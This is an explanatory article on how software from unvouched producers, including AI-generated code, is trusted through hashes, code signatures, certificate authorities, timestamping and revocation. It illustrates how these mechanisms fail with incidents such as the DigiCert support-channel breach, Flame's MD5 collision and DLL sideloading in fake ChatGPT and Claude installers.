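# Trust in software from producers who cannot be vouched for, including AI-generated code

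## Trusting the producer of code or checking the code itself

In computer security, untrusted code is software that the person running it cannot assume will behave well. Most software starts out that way for its users because somebody else wrote it. A program can usually do whatever its user could do on the same computer, including reading files, changing them and sending them elsewhere. Anyone who installs a program therefore has to rely on its maker, on an authority that vouches for the maker, or on an examination of the program itself. Digital signatures, certificates and build records help identify the maker. Tests and mathematical proof help check how the program behaves, and confinement limits what it can do.

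Suppose a company installs version 2.1 of a small file-parsing library, which is code that other programs call to turn a file into data they can use. The company might use it to read the invoices that customers upload. A few outside developers wrote the library, a build system turned their source code into an installable file, and the company downloaded that file from a package registry, a public server that distributes such files. The library runs inside the company's invoicing program and can access everything that program can.

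SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and now in version 1.2, is an industry standard that has fixed names for the parties. The producer creates software and provides it to others. The consumer uses it, and may check it or leave the checking to someone else, such as the registry. The file that passes between them is an artifact. About the artifact in this example, the company may want to know four things:

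- Is the file unaltered since its producer released it?
- Who produced it?
- How did they make it, from which source code and on which build system?
- What will it do when it runs?

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, as some of the attacks that SLSA lists show. An attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage area from which Codecov's users downloaded directly, so they got a file that Codecov had not made. An attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its purported source code. At SolarWinds, the attacker broke into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behavior during each build, so the malicious files came from the producer's own build process. SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program, was itself malicious, so a customer who had exactly the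 file its maker intended still had malware.

### What a hash can show

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of practically any size. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several such functions. One of them, SHA-256, pads the file, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and processes the blocks in order, updating a running value with each one. The final 256-bit value is the digest. Everyone who runs SHA-256 on the same file gets the same digest.

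NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given digest, or to find two different messages that share a digest. Such pairs must exist, since there are far more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible digests. The claim that nobody can find them is based on experience rather than proof. Matching pairs would matter most when the producer is suspect, because a producer who could make one could show a reviewer a harmless file and ship a malicious one with the same digest.

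If the company has the right digest for version 2.1, it can compute the digest of the file it downloaded and compare the two. Changing even one character anywhere in the library will, with very high probability, change the digest. But computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace the file on a web page can also post the replacement's digest next to it. Hashing means the company has to trust only 32 bytes instead of a large file, but it still has to get those 32 bytes from somewhere the attacker cannot reach. A matching digest also doesn't show who made the file or how.

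### What a signature can show

Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), each signer has a pair of mathematically related keys. The signer must keep the private key secret and uses it to generate digital signatures, which anyone can verify with the public key.

RSA is the easiest to follow of the three techniques in the standard. The producer picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. Knowing p and q, the producer can work out a private exponent d that undoes e. If a number smaller than n is raised to the power d and then to the power e, the remainder after division by n is the original number. To sign a file with digest m, the producer computes s = mᵈ mod n. The consumer computes sᵉ mod n and the digest of the file that arrived, and accepts the signature if the two agree.

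For example, let p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33, and let e = 3 and d = 7. The producer signs a digest of 4 by computing 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The consumer computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the digest. If someone had altered the file so that its digest was 5, the check would have failed. Real schemes pad the digest before signing it and use much larger numbers. Anyone can factor 33 and work out d, but NIST requires n to have at least 2,048 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on an ordinary computer. Quantum computers may eventually change this, and in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two signature standards designed to resist them, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page.

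A signature protects the company better than a bare digest because an attacker who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature for the new one. The company needs to get the producer's public key from a reliable source only once, and can use it again when version 2.2 comes out. It can also show the signature to others, and the signer cannot easily deny it later, a property NIST calls non-repudiation.

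A signature ties a file to a key, so it doesn't by itself establish who made the file. NIST points out that anyone can generate a matching pair of keys, sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. Someone has to bind the key to a name, usually with a certificate, which is a signed statement from an organization that has checked the owner's identity. The owner also has to keep the private key secret, because a thief's signatures verify just as well. According to NIST, a failed check shows only that the signature does not verify with that key and format, not whether the data is correct.

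Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) explain in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that a code signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed, which need not be the person who wrote it. They treat the developer and the signer as separate roles, sometimes in separate organizations, and say the signer "may" take additional steps to verify that the code is trustworthy. Their list of threats to a signing system includes the signing of malicious code, which the cryptography does not prevent.

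A signature on the library also doesn't show how the producer made it. For that, the company needs provenance, which SLSA's *Terminology* defines as metadata describing how a build produced its outputs, including the platform that ran the build and the parameters supplied to it. A build platform can write and sign this record. The signature protects the record as it would any other file, but whether the record is true depends on the platform.

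Even an accurate build record does not show what the code does. *Generating provenance statements*, from the documentation of npm, a large registry for JavaScript packages, warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package has no malicious code. Provenance gives developers a verifiable link to the source code and build instructions, which they can then audit. SLSA's levels likewise do not show whether developers followed secure coding practices, and they do not address organizations that deliberately produce malicious software. The company could have a valid signature and a complete build record for version 2.1 and still not know how the parser handles a malformed invoice.

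### Why no program can inspect every program

No inspection program can correctly report, for every piece of software, whether that software behaves as it should. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text reads. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine whether each program has it, unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does.

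Suppose someone had an inspector that could always determine whether a program is a correct invoice parser. For any program A and input I, one can write a program T that runs A on I, discards the result, and then does exactly what a known correct parser does. T parses invoices correctly if A stops on I, but never parses anything if A runs forever. Anyone with the inspector could therefore find out whether A stops on I by submitting T. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether the program stops (the halting problem), so the inspector cannot exist. The same construction works for other behavioral properties.

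The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but many individual programs are easy to check. A careful reader can work out what a twenty-line function with no loops will do. The theorem also does not cover questions about the text, such as whether the source code contains a certain instruction. A tool can reject every program it cannot clear, though it will also reject some good ones. The type checkers built into many programming languages do roughly that. The consumer can also require the producer to attach extra information that makes the check routine. Finally, the theorem applies to idealized machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but one gigabyte of memory already has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states.

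How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether the producer cooperates. Developers who want their parser checked can keep it simple and document what each part relies on, but developers with something to hide can write code that the available tools can neither verify nor reject. A consumer who accepts such code because no tool found anything wrong loses the guarantee that checking provides. Rejecting it preserves the guarantee but also excludes some harmless software.

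### Personal authority and the alternative

The company can therefore come to trust version 2.1 in two ways. It can establish who made the library, decide that they are competent and honest, and accept what they release. Or it can examine the library itself and establish something about it that is true regardless of who wrote it.

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula objected to trusting code on the basis of who produced it. He considered cases such as an operating system that lets application code run in the same memory as its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. The kernel's owner needs to know that the foreign code respects the kernel's rules. Cryptography can ensure that a trusted person or compiler produced the code, but Necula called this "weak because of its dependency on personal authority". Even trusted people, or the compilers they write, occasionally make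 errors and may act maliciously.

The objection is stronger for error than for malice. A signature helps somewhat against malice, because it leaves evidence that others can verify, and the signer may have a business or a reputation to lose. Against honest error, it only improves the company's odds, assuming that careful people make fewer mistakes. Even the most conscientious maintainer may write code that mishandles a file whose header gives the wrong length, and a valid signature shows only that the code has not changed since it was signed.

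Trust in a producer, however, also covers requirements that nobody has written down. A company that trusts the maintainers trusts them not to drop the currency from an invoice or make the program ten times slower, even if it has never listed these requirements. A check on the code covers only the property being checked. In Necula's proposal, the producer supplies a proof with the code, and the consumer checks the proof. This establishes that the code obeys a safety policy the consumer has defined, but a parser could obey that policy and still get every invoice total wrong.

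Checking the code itself also requires trust. Necula's consumer must still trust the program that checks the proof and trust that the safety policy is sound. These are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Only a fault inside the base can make the claim false. SLSA calls trusted computing bases "unavoidable" and recommends keeping them small. Suppose the claim is that the parser never writes outside its own memory. If the company believes this because it trusts the maintainers, the base includes the maintainers, their computers, their signing key and their build system. If the company believes it because a proof checker accepted a proof, the base shrinks to the checker, the policy and the machine on which everything runs, but somebody has to write the proof.

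SLSA falls somewhere between the two routes. One of its principles is "Trust code, not individuals", because code is static and analyzable, whereas individuals make mistakes, lose control of their credentials and sometimes act maliciously. This is close to Necula's complaint, but SLSA's remedy is for consumers to trust a small number of build platforms, instead of many thousands of developers with permission to upload packages, and to verify automatically that each artifact came from one of those platforms. This verification traces the artifact back to the right source code, but somebody still has to read that code.

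The choice becomes harder to avoid when the author is an AI model. SLSA defines source, the point at which its records begin, as an artifact that persons directly authored or reviewed. If a model wrote version 2.1 and nobody reviewed it, the library has no source in that sense. If a developer did review it, the company is relying on that review. SLSA's signed build records are also meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who might be fired, but no one can fire or sue a model. The firm that operates the model can sign the code and accept responsibility for it. That has some value, but the signature cannot guarantee how the model behaves if the firm cannot. A company that installs such code therefore has to rely more on whoever reviewed it, or on checks of the code itself.

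## How a code signature is made and checked

Before the company can rely on the developers of version 2.1, it must confirm that the file came from them. On Windows and macOS, this usually depends on a code signature backed by a certificate. Suppose the developers have set up a small firm, the publisher, that distributes the library as a Windows file.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities (CAs) and of companies, such as Microsoft, whose software relies on certificates, sets the rules for code-signing certificates. The current rules are in the Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), version 3.11.0. The rules apply to CAs that operating systems trust by default, and independent auditors must check at least once a year that these CAs comply.

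### Getting a key and a certificate

The publisher first generates a private key, sk, and a public key, pk. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required every publisher to generate, store and use the private key in a certified hardware module, a tamper-resistant device such as a USB token. The publisher's computer sends a digest to the module, which returns a signature without revealing the key. The publisher can own the module, rent one in the cloud or use a signing service that holds the key. An RSA key must have at least 3,072 bits, which is more than NIST's general minimum.

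Before June 2023, a CA issuing an ordinary certificate needed only the publisher's promise to protect the key, and the publisher could keep it on an uncertified USB token. The CA must now verify how the key is protected. It can ship a module with the key already inside, or check a statement, signed by the module, that the key was generated there and will not be exported. It can also accept an IT audit, although the audit's reliability depends on how careful the auditor was.

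The module makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder may still be able to use the key in place. Once the publisher has unlocked its token to sign a release, malware on the same computer could send the token another digest to sign. The token cannot distinguish a digest of the parser from a digest of a virus. The intruder loses access when the publisher unplugs the token, whereas a copied key would keep working anywhere.

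The CA then verifies the firm's legal identity and address through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. It also uses contact details it has verified independently to confirm that the person requesting the certificate has the firm's authority. If the firm is less than three years old, the CA must verify that person's identity too.

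The CA also checks its records of certificates it has revoked because they were used to sign "Suspect Code", the Forum's term for code with malicious functions or serious vulnerabilities. It must refuse any applicant it has found to have signed such code intentionally. Nobody at the CA examines the library, and the certificate will cover whatever the firm signs with the key, including software the firm has not yet written.

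The certificate is a short file. According to *Code Signing* by SignPath, a company that sells signing tools, it contains the publisher's verified legal name and public key, a serial number, a validity period, the permitted uses of the key, and the CA's name and signature.

### Signing and timestamping

Let m be the library file and H a hash function such as SHA-256. The publisher computes the signature

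s = Sign(sk, H(m))

and anyone with the public key can check it by computing

Verify(pk, H(m), s)

which gives either true or false. In the RSA example with p = 3 and q = 11, Sign raised the digest to the private exponent and Verify reversed this with the public one.

Windows uses a signature format called Authenticode. The signature block must contain the file's hash, the publisher's signature and the certificates that bind the publisher's key to a legal entity, according to a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026), a computer security site. The block usually sits inside the signed file, so the hash calculation skips the block because adding the signature would otherwise change the hash.

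The publisher should also get a timestamp. It sends a hash of s to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the time t from its own clock and signs the two together:

T = Sign(sk_T, H(H(s), t))

Here sk_T is the authority's private key. The authority never receives the library, and T shows only that the signature existed by time t. The publisher's clock is not reliable evidence of the time, because a thief with the key could set a clock to any date. The CA/Browser Forum requires each CA that issues code-signing certificates to run a timestamp authority and to synchronize that authority's clock with an official time source at least every 24 hours.

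### The checks on the company's computer

When the library arrives, the company's computer first computes H(m) and compares it with the digest in the signature block. To pass this check with a different file, an attacker would need one with the same digest, and nobody knows how to find such a file for SHA-256.

The computer then evaluates Verify(pk, H(m), s). To forge a valid signature, an attacker would need the private key sk, the use of the module that holds it, or a way to compute it from pk. A large quantum computer might be able to compute sk from pk, since the Forum's rules allow only RSA, DSA and ECDSA signatures, and all three are vulnerable to quantum attack. According to minutes from May 2026, Microsoft's representative estimated that the company's platform would probably support quantum-resistant code signing during 2027 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026).

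A result of "true" ties the file to pk, but the computer still needs a reason to believe that pk belongs to the publisher. It gets one by following a chain of certificates. The publisher's certificate carries the signature of an intermediate CA, whose own certificate carries the signature of a root CA. If c₁ and c₂ are the contents of these two certificates and s₁ and s₂ the signatures on them, the computer evaluates

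Verify(pk_intermediate, H(c₁), s₁) and Verify(pk_root, H(c₂), s₂).

The root CA signs its own certificate, which proves nothing, since anyone can do the same. The computer accepts this certificate because it is in the root store, the operating system's built-in list of trusted root certificates. Microsoft therefore tells software vendors to get their certificates from a CA that Windows trusts by default.

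An attacker could get past the chain check by deceiving a CA, stealing a CA's key or adding a root certificate to the company's computer. Choosing a careful CA gives a publisher little protection, because an attacker can try to get a certificate in the publisher's name from any other CA in the store.

The computer next checks whether the certificate permits code signing. The CA/Browser Forum requires code-signing certificates to list that purpose and forbids them from permitting use for websites or for issuing other certificates. If computers skipped this check, anyone with a website certificate could sign software with it, and a software publisher could use its certificate to issue others in other firms' names. To get past this check, an attacker would need a computer that skips it or a CA that had issued a certificate with the wrong purposes.

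The computer also compares the certificate's validity period with the time in the timestamp, or with its own clock if there is no timestamp. To pass this check with the key to an expired certificate, an attacker would have to get a timestamp authority to sign a false date. If the file had no timestamp, the attacker would only have to turn back the clock on the company's computer.

Finally, the computer checks whether the CA has revoked the certificate. It can look for the certificate's serial number on the CA's signed revocation list or, if the CA offers the service, query an online status server. The CA/Browser Forum requires CAs to reissue these lists at least every seven days and lets each list remain current for up to ten. A computer that relies on a stored copy could therefore accept a revoked certificate for several days. An attacker can also block the connection to the CA. The computer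 must then either reject software that may be good or accept it without knowing whether the certificate has been revoked, which lets the attacker bypass the check.

Passing all these checks shows only that some publisher with an acceptable certificate signed the file. A criminal who registers a firm and buys a certificate can pass them too, so the company also has to compare the name in the certificate with the one it expected. In Windows this is a separate step. Microsoft's *Get information from Authenticode Signed Executables* explains that a program can verify a signature with the WinVerifyTrust function but may have to get the signer's certificate details another way.

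### Expiry, revocation and the choice of date

Suppose the CA issued the publisher's certificate on 1 April 2026 for the maximum of 460 days, so it expires in early July 2027. The publisher signed and timestamped version 2.1 on 10 June 2026. If the company reinstalls the library in 2028, the computer can still accept the signature because the timestamp shows that it existed while the certificate was valid. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* gives this as the purpose of timestamping. Without a timestamp, the computer could not distinguish the publisher's signature from one made in 2028 with an old key.

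The timestamp also matters if someone misuses the key. Suppose an intruder gets access to the publisher's module on 3 September 2026 and uses it to sign and timestamp some malware on 5 September. The publisher, unaware of this, releases version 2.2 on 12 September and discovers the break-in on 20 September. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, the CA must revoke the certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence of the compromise. It also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies, and software should continue to accept files with earlier timestamps. The choice determines which files remain valid:

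| Revocation date | Version 2.1 (10 June) | Malware (5 September) | Version 2.2 (12 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September, the discovery | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 3 September, the break-in | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 1 April, the issue of the certificate | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

DigiCert, a CA, advises publishers always to timestamp their software, partly because anything they signed before the revocation date will continue to work, including the malware in the first row. The Forum therefore recommends setting the revocation date to the earliest date of suspected compromise, so here the publisher must sign version 2.2 again with a new key. If nobody knows when the break-in began, an earlier date is safer but disables more legitimate software. The CA can change the date if it learns more.

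The Forum acknowledges that backdating a revocation departs from the best practice in RFC 5280, the general internet standard for certificates. The Forum allows backdating because existing software treats the revocation date as the date the certificate became invalid.

If the intruder left out the timestamp, any computer that had learned of the revocation would reject the malware, whichever date the CA chose. But if the intruder obtained a false timestamp from August, the malware's signature would remain valid even with a revocation date of 3 September. The arrangement therefore depends on honest timestamp authorities as well as honest CAs.

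The 460-day limit took effect on 1 March 2026. Certificates issued before then could last 39 months, so some may remain valid until May 2029. Microsoft proposed the change, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records that seven CAs voted for it and two abstained. Among companies whose software relies on certificates, only Microsoft voted, and it voted in favor.

A shorter certificate lifetime gives an undetected thief less time to make new signatures that computers will accept, but it does not affect signatures the thief has already timestamped. It also does not guarantee a new identity check with each new certificate, because a CA may reuse evidence up to 825 days old for ordinary certificates.

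### Ordinary and extended-validation certificates

A publisher can also apply for an extended-validation (EV) certificate, for which the CA investigates the applicant more thoroughly. The CA/Browser Forum rules for the two compare as follows:

| | Ordinary certificate | EV certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations, including sole proprietorships |
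| What the CA verifies | Legal identity, address and authority to make the request | Also a physical place of business, actual business activity and the authority of the people who approve the request and sign the contract |
| Age of reused evidence | Up to 825 days | Generally up to 398 days |
| CA's liability | The CA may disclaim it if it followed the rules | The CA may not cap it below $2,000 per publisher or user for each certificate |
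| Key storage | Certified hardware | Certified hardware |
| Maximum lifetime | 460 days | 460 days |

No employee of a CA may both validate and approve the same EV request. For some applicants, such as partnerships, someone must also meet an owner or officer in person and examine their identity documents. Another advantage of EV was that it required keys to be held in hardware, but in June 2023 the Forum extended this requirement to ordinary certificates. Since 15 September 2026, every new certificate for a publisher has had to contain a standard identifier that software can use to determine the certificate's type.

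The additional checks make it more expensive to obtain a certificate for a sham firm, and they give an injured customer a better chance of finding someone to sue. They don't involve inspecting any software.

### Authenticode and Apple's notarization

With Authenticode, a publisher can sign an ordinary application without sending it to Microsoft or anyone else. According to the format description at Openwall, the signature itself gives no information about the software's intent or quality, except under signing schemes that require the software to pass certain tests first.

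Apple applies a limited test of this kind to Mac apps that developers distribute outside its App Store. The developer signs the app with a Developer ID certificate, which Apple issues itself, and sends a copy to Apple. According to Apple's *Notarization*, Apple scans the app for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. The developer attaches the ticket to the app so that Gatekeeper, a part of macOS, can verify it when a user first opens the app, even offline.

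If an app later turns out to be malicious, Apple can issue a revocation ticket that contains the app's hash. This can block that one file and leave the developer's other software alone. If Apple instead revokes the certificate, users can no longer install any app signed with it, or launch one they have already installed, according to Apple's *Developer ID*. In the example of the September break-in, a revocation ticket could block the malware without affecting either version of the library. But Apple would first have to find the malware, whereas a revocation date also covers malicious files that nobody has discovered.

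Notarization gives the user some information about the code, which an ordinary signature does not. But its scan for known malware can miss new malware and isn't meant to find honest mistakes. A ticket also doesn't show that the app met all of Apple's current requirements. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* recommends that developers submit older releases too, including unsigned ones, and explains that the company relaxes some of these requirements for them.

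The two systems also place trust in different organizations. A Windows user depends on every CA in the root store to check identities properly. A Mac user who installs only Developer ID software depends on Apple for the identity check, the scan and the decision to block an app. Apple's system has fewer organizations that can issue a false certificate, but a mistake or policy change by Apple can stop any developer's software.

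### What a valid signature establishes

A valid, timestamped signature on version 2.1 shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes no later than time t. It also shows that a CA had checked the identity of the publisher named in the certificate, and that by time t the certificate had not expired or, as far as the CA has announced, become invalid. This assumes that the cryptography is sound, the CA and the timestamp authority did their work honestly, and the company's computer has an intact root store and current revocation information.

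The signature leaves the following open:

- Whether the publisher approved the release, since an intruder may have used the key.
- Who wrote the code. Microsoft describes Authenticode as a guarantee of authorship, but the CA/Browser Forum defines the subject of a certificate as the entity responsible for distributing the software. The author could be an employee, a stranger or an AI model.
- Which source code the file came from, and what happened to it during the build.
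- Whether this is the file the company wanted. The certificate identifies a publisher and not a particular piece of software, so an attacker could supply an old version of the library with a known flaw and a valid signature.
- What the library will do when it runs. The CA has the publisher's contractual promise not to sign Suspect Code, and it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours once it has reasonable assurance that the publisher has done so. By then, the company may already have run the file.

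## How certificate authorities and key holders fail

A malicious file can pass all the checks on the company's computer if something those checks depend on has failed. Attackers have caused such failures by breaking into CAs, deceiving them, stealing publishers' keys and breaking hash functions. They have also found ways to run their own code beside a properly signed program.

### An intruder inside the authority

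In April 2026 an intruder obtained code-signing certificates from DigiCert, a large certificate authority. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarizes DigiCert's incident report step by step.

On 2 April the attacker posed as a customer in DigiCert's support chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It contained a .scr file, a screensaver format that Windows runs as a program. Security software blocked four delivery attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert found the infection the next day, isolated the machine and concluded that the incident was over.

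The same trick had worked on a second analyst. The monitoring software on that analyst's computer was "absent, degraded, or non-reporting", according to the report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*. The first investigation had not checked whether the software was running on every exposed machine.

Support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer sees it. They could not place or manage orders this way, but they could see the initialization codes for EV certificates that DigiCert had approved and the customer had not yet collected. A customer uses such a code to activate the hardware token for signing. Anyone with the code and an approved order could get the certificate, so the attacker collected certificates meant for DigiCert's customers.

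The safeguards described in the previous section did not prevent this. Even perfect investigation of every customer would not have helped, because the attacker only had to collect the resulting certificates. Keeping keys in hardware doesn't help if the wrong person activates the hardware. DigiCert's analysts also used a login method that resists phishing, but the attacker was working from an analyst's computer, which was already logged in.

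The attacker used the certificates to sign malware known as Zhong Stealer. From 5 April, outsiders reported to DigiCert that its certificates were appearing on malware, but DigiCert at first treated the reports as routine. Aaron Walton's team at Expel, a security company, had followed this malware for years, according to Walton (2026), *Introducing CylindricalCanine*. The Cert Graveyard project has documented 75 certificates used to sign it since 2024. Expel noticed that the group behind it had started using DigiCert certificates, some in the names of companies that had previously held valid ones from DigiCert. Expel reported this, and DigiCert reopened its investigation. SecurityWeek dates the discovery of the second infected computer to 14 April, twelve days after the attack.

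DigiCert tied 27 certificates to the attacker, 11 identified by outside reports and 16 by its own investigation. As a precaution, it also revoked 33 others whose codes the attacker might have seen. DigiCert revoked all 60 within 24 hours of discovery and backdated each revocation to the day of issue, so a timestamp could not keep the malware's signatures valid.

DigiCert said it was "lucky" that a researcher had reported the misuse and worked with its support team, since it might otherwise never have found the second computer. In a short statement, DigiCert (2026) later wrote that the certificates "were quickly revoked". It did revoke certificates quickly once it had identified them, but the attacker had access for much longer. The Hacker News quotes DigiCert's admission that its threat model had not covered the viewing of codes through a compromised analyst account. DigiCert now hides the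 codes from analysts viewing a customer's account.

### Deceiving the authority

The operators of the TamperedChef malware campaign got certificates by applying for them. They used advertisements and search results to distribute malicious programs that also did what they promised, such as editing PDFs or opening manuals. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, the programs had valid EV certificates, obtained through a rotating set of shell companies registered in the United States. When a CA revoked one certificate, the operators used another company to get a replacement. RH-ISAC's *EvilAI Malware Impersonating AI Tools to Target Manufacturing & Retail and Hospitality* describes the campaign under its other name, EvilAI. The programs copied data from the victim's browser and prepared the computer for further malware.

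A registered shell company will pass a CA's check that it exists. The EV rules also require evidence of actual business activity, but a firm that distributes a working PDF editor may be able to supply some. A CA must also refuse applicants it has caught intentionally signing malware, but the same people can easily evade this rule by applying through a different company.

Some attackers don't need a new company to get another certificate. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese security firm QI-ANXIN found certificates for near-copies of the same company name. One replaced the capital "I" in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase "l", and another replaced an ordinary space with an invisible character. After Sectigo, a CA, revoked one attacker's first two certificates, the attacker obtained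 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities.

Other criminals use the identities of real people. Microsoft decides which CAs Windows trusts, and it also runs Artifact Signing, a service that checks developers' identities and signs their software. In The Hacker News' *Microsoft Takes Down Malware-Signing Service Behind Ransomware Attacks* (2026), Microsoft says that a group it calls Fox Tempest "very likely" used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass these checks. From May 2025, Fox Tempest signed malware for other criminals, who disguised it as programs such as Microsoft Teams. The group created more than a thousand certificates, each valid for 72 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*.

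### Stealing a publisher's key

A CA can do everything right and still have its certificate end up on malware. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its makers used private keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies, to sign some of its drivers, which run with the highest privileges in Windows. The certificates correctly identified both companies. After the CA revoked Realtek's certificate, researchers found another driver signed with JMicron's key.

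Misuse of a stolen key is hard to notice because the publisher keeps using it too. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates continued to appear on harmless software after the theft. They also measured how long VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, took to first detect a malicious file after it was signed. The average was 66 days for stolen keys, 25 days for certificates obtained with a stolen identity, and 39 days for those obtained with an invented one.

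### Breaking the hash function

The makers of Flame, a piece of spying software that researchers discovered in 2012, got a usable certificate by attacking the hash function MD5. They prepared the contents of two certificates, c and c′, so that

H(c) = H(c′).

The attackers behind the Flame malware created two certificates, c and c′, with the same digest. Certificate c was one that a Microsoft licensing service would issue to a customer, while c′ could be used to sign code for current versions of Windows. Microsoft signed c with its private key sk, computing s = Sign(sk, H(c)). Because the signature depends only on the digest, s was also valid for c′. The attackers copied s onto c′ and used that certificate to pass off Flame as an update from Microsoft.

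For any hash function with a b-bit digest, someone trying files at random can expect to find two with the same digest after about 2 to the power of b/2 attempts. That is about 2⁶⁴ attempts for MD5, which has a 128-bit digest, and 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256. MD5 also has flaws that allow attackers to find a matching pair with much less computation. Researchers had published such pairs in 2004, eight years before the discovery of Flame, so the failure was largely that the industry was slow to replace a function it knew was weak. Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013, and Zhao and colleagues consider such attacks to have been largely impractical since then.

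### An authority that loses its standing

In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to issue more than 500 false certificates. One was for Google's websites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. It had missed the Google certificate, which came to light at the end of August. Browser makers and Microsoft then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

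The false certificates were for websites, but an operating system can remove a code-signing CA from its root store in the same way. Removal also harms the CA's honest customers, who in DigiNotar's case included the Dutch government. Removing a larger CA stops more software from working, so the threat is less credible against a CA with many customers. In 2026, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, mistook DigiCert's root certificates for malware and deleted them from some computers. The error was unrelated to the April breach, and Microsoft soon corrected it. A computer without the root certificate cannot complete the chain for any publisher that depends on it.

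### Files that the signature does not cover

In a campaign that the security company Check Point calls Yoba, the attackers did not need their own certificate or key. They set up projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and presented them as desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), each download contained a genuine program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic, along with a malicious DLL, a library file that a Windows program loads when it runs.

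When a program requests a library by name, Windows often looks first in the program's own folder. An attacker who puts a file with that name there can get the program to load it. This is called DLL sideloading. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the signed program in the Yoba downloads was called Setup.exe. Its digest matched, its certificate was valid and the certificate carried the name the user expected. But the digest covered only Setup.exe, not the malicious library that ran inside the same process.

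Check Point found no sign that the attackers had compromised OpenAI or Anthropic. The malware installed a cryptocurrency miner, but its operator could have used it to run almost anything else. In ITPro's *Hackers are using GitHub to push fake ChatGPT and Claude apps*, Check Point advises organizations to verify AI software at its source. This would have helped because the official download would not have included the extra file. Checking only the signature on Setup.exe would not have revealed that file, since OpenAI or Anthropic had in fact signed Setup.exe.

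The company in the running example has a similar problem, because the signature on its invoicing program does not cover a separate parsing library that the program loads, unless the program or the operating system also checks the library.

### Measurements of signed malware

Kim and colleagues (2017) carried out the first systematic study of signed malware, which was based on 111 abused certificates, according to Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues did a much larger study. They collected signed Windows files from a public malware archive and a security company, covering May 2006 to October 2024, and kept those that at least three antivirus engines flagged as malicious. Of these 3,216,113 files, 1,330,838 were malware and the rest were less harmful programs such as adware.

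Most of the malware had no valid signature. In 1,092,762 cases, or about 82%, the signature did not match the file or had the wrong format, often because the attacker had copied it from another program. Windows warns users about such files. Another 228,206 files, about 17%, had certificates from publicly trusted CAs. The two studies reached similar results on how CAs dealt with these certificates:

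| | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates used to sign malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |
| Revocation date too late to cover all the malware | 7 of 27 (26%) | 322 of 1,354 checked (24%) |

The two teams collected their samples differently, so the lower revocation rate does not show that CAs have become worse. In the newer data, revocations are concentrated among certificates issued in recent years, which suggests that CAs now pay more attention. But even with revocation taken into account, 91,346 of the 228,206 files passed Microsoft's signature-checking tool when Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper.

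CAs can no longer revoke some of these certificates. A CA has to sign its revocation list, and Windows by default requires it to use the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. The CA may have had to destroy that key after the intermediate certificate expired, but the malware's signature remains valid because of its timestamp. Zhao and colleagues call certificates in this situation "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 abused certificates still unrevoked met the conditions. One major CA confirmed that this was why it could not revoke a certificate they had reported.

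The study gives much less evidence about which failure is most common. The researchers relied on CAs to publish a reason for revocation, so they could assign a cause to only 536 of the 11,797 certificates, about 5%. If a CA indicated that someone had obtained a certificate under false pretenses, the researchers looked for the named company in a business database. They classified the identity as stolen if the company was listed and as fake if it was not. A properly registered shell company, like those used for TamperedChef, would therefore tend to count as a stolen identity.

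The sample also consists of files that antivirus engines had already detected, so it cannot show how much signed malware those engines miss or how likely a validly signed file is to be malicious.

### Why more authorities mean more risk

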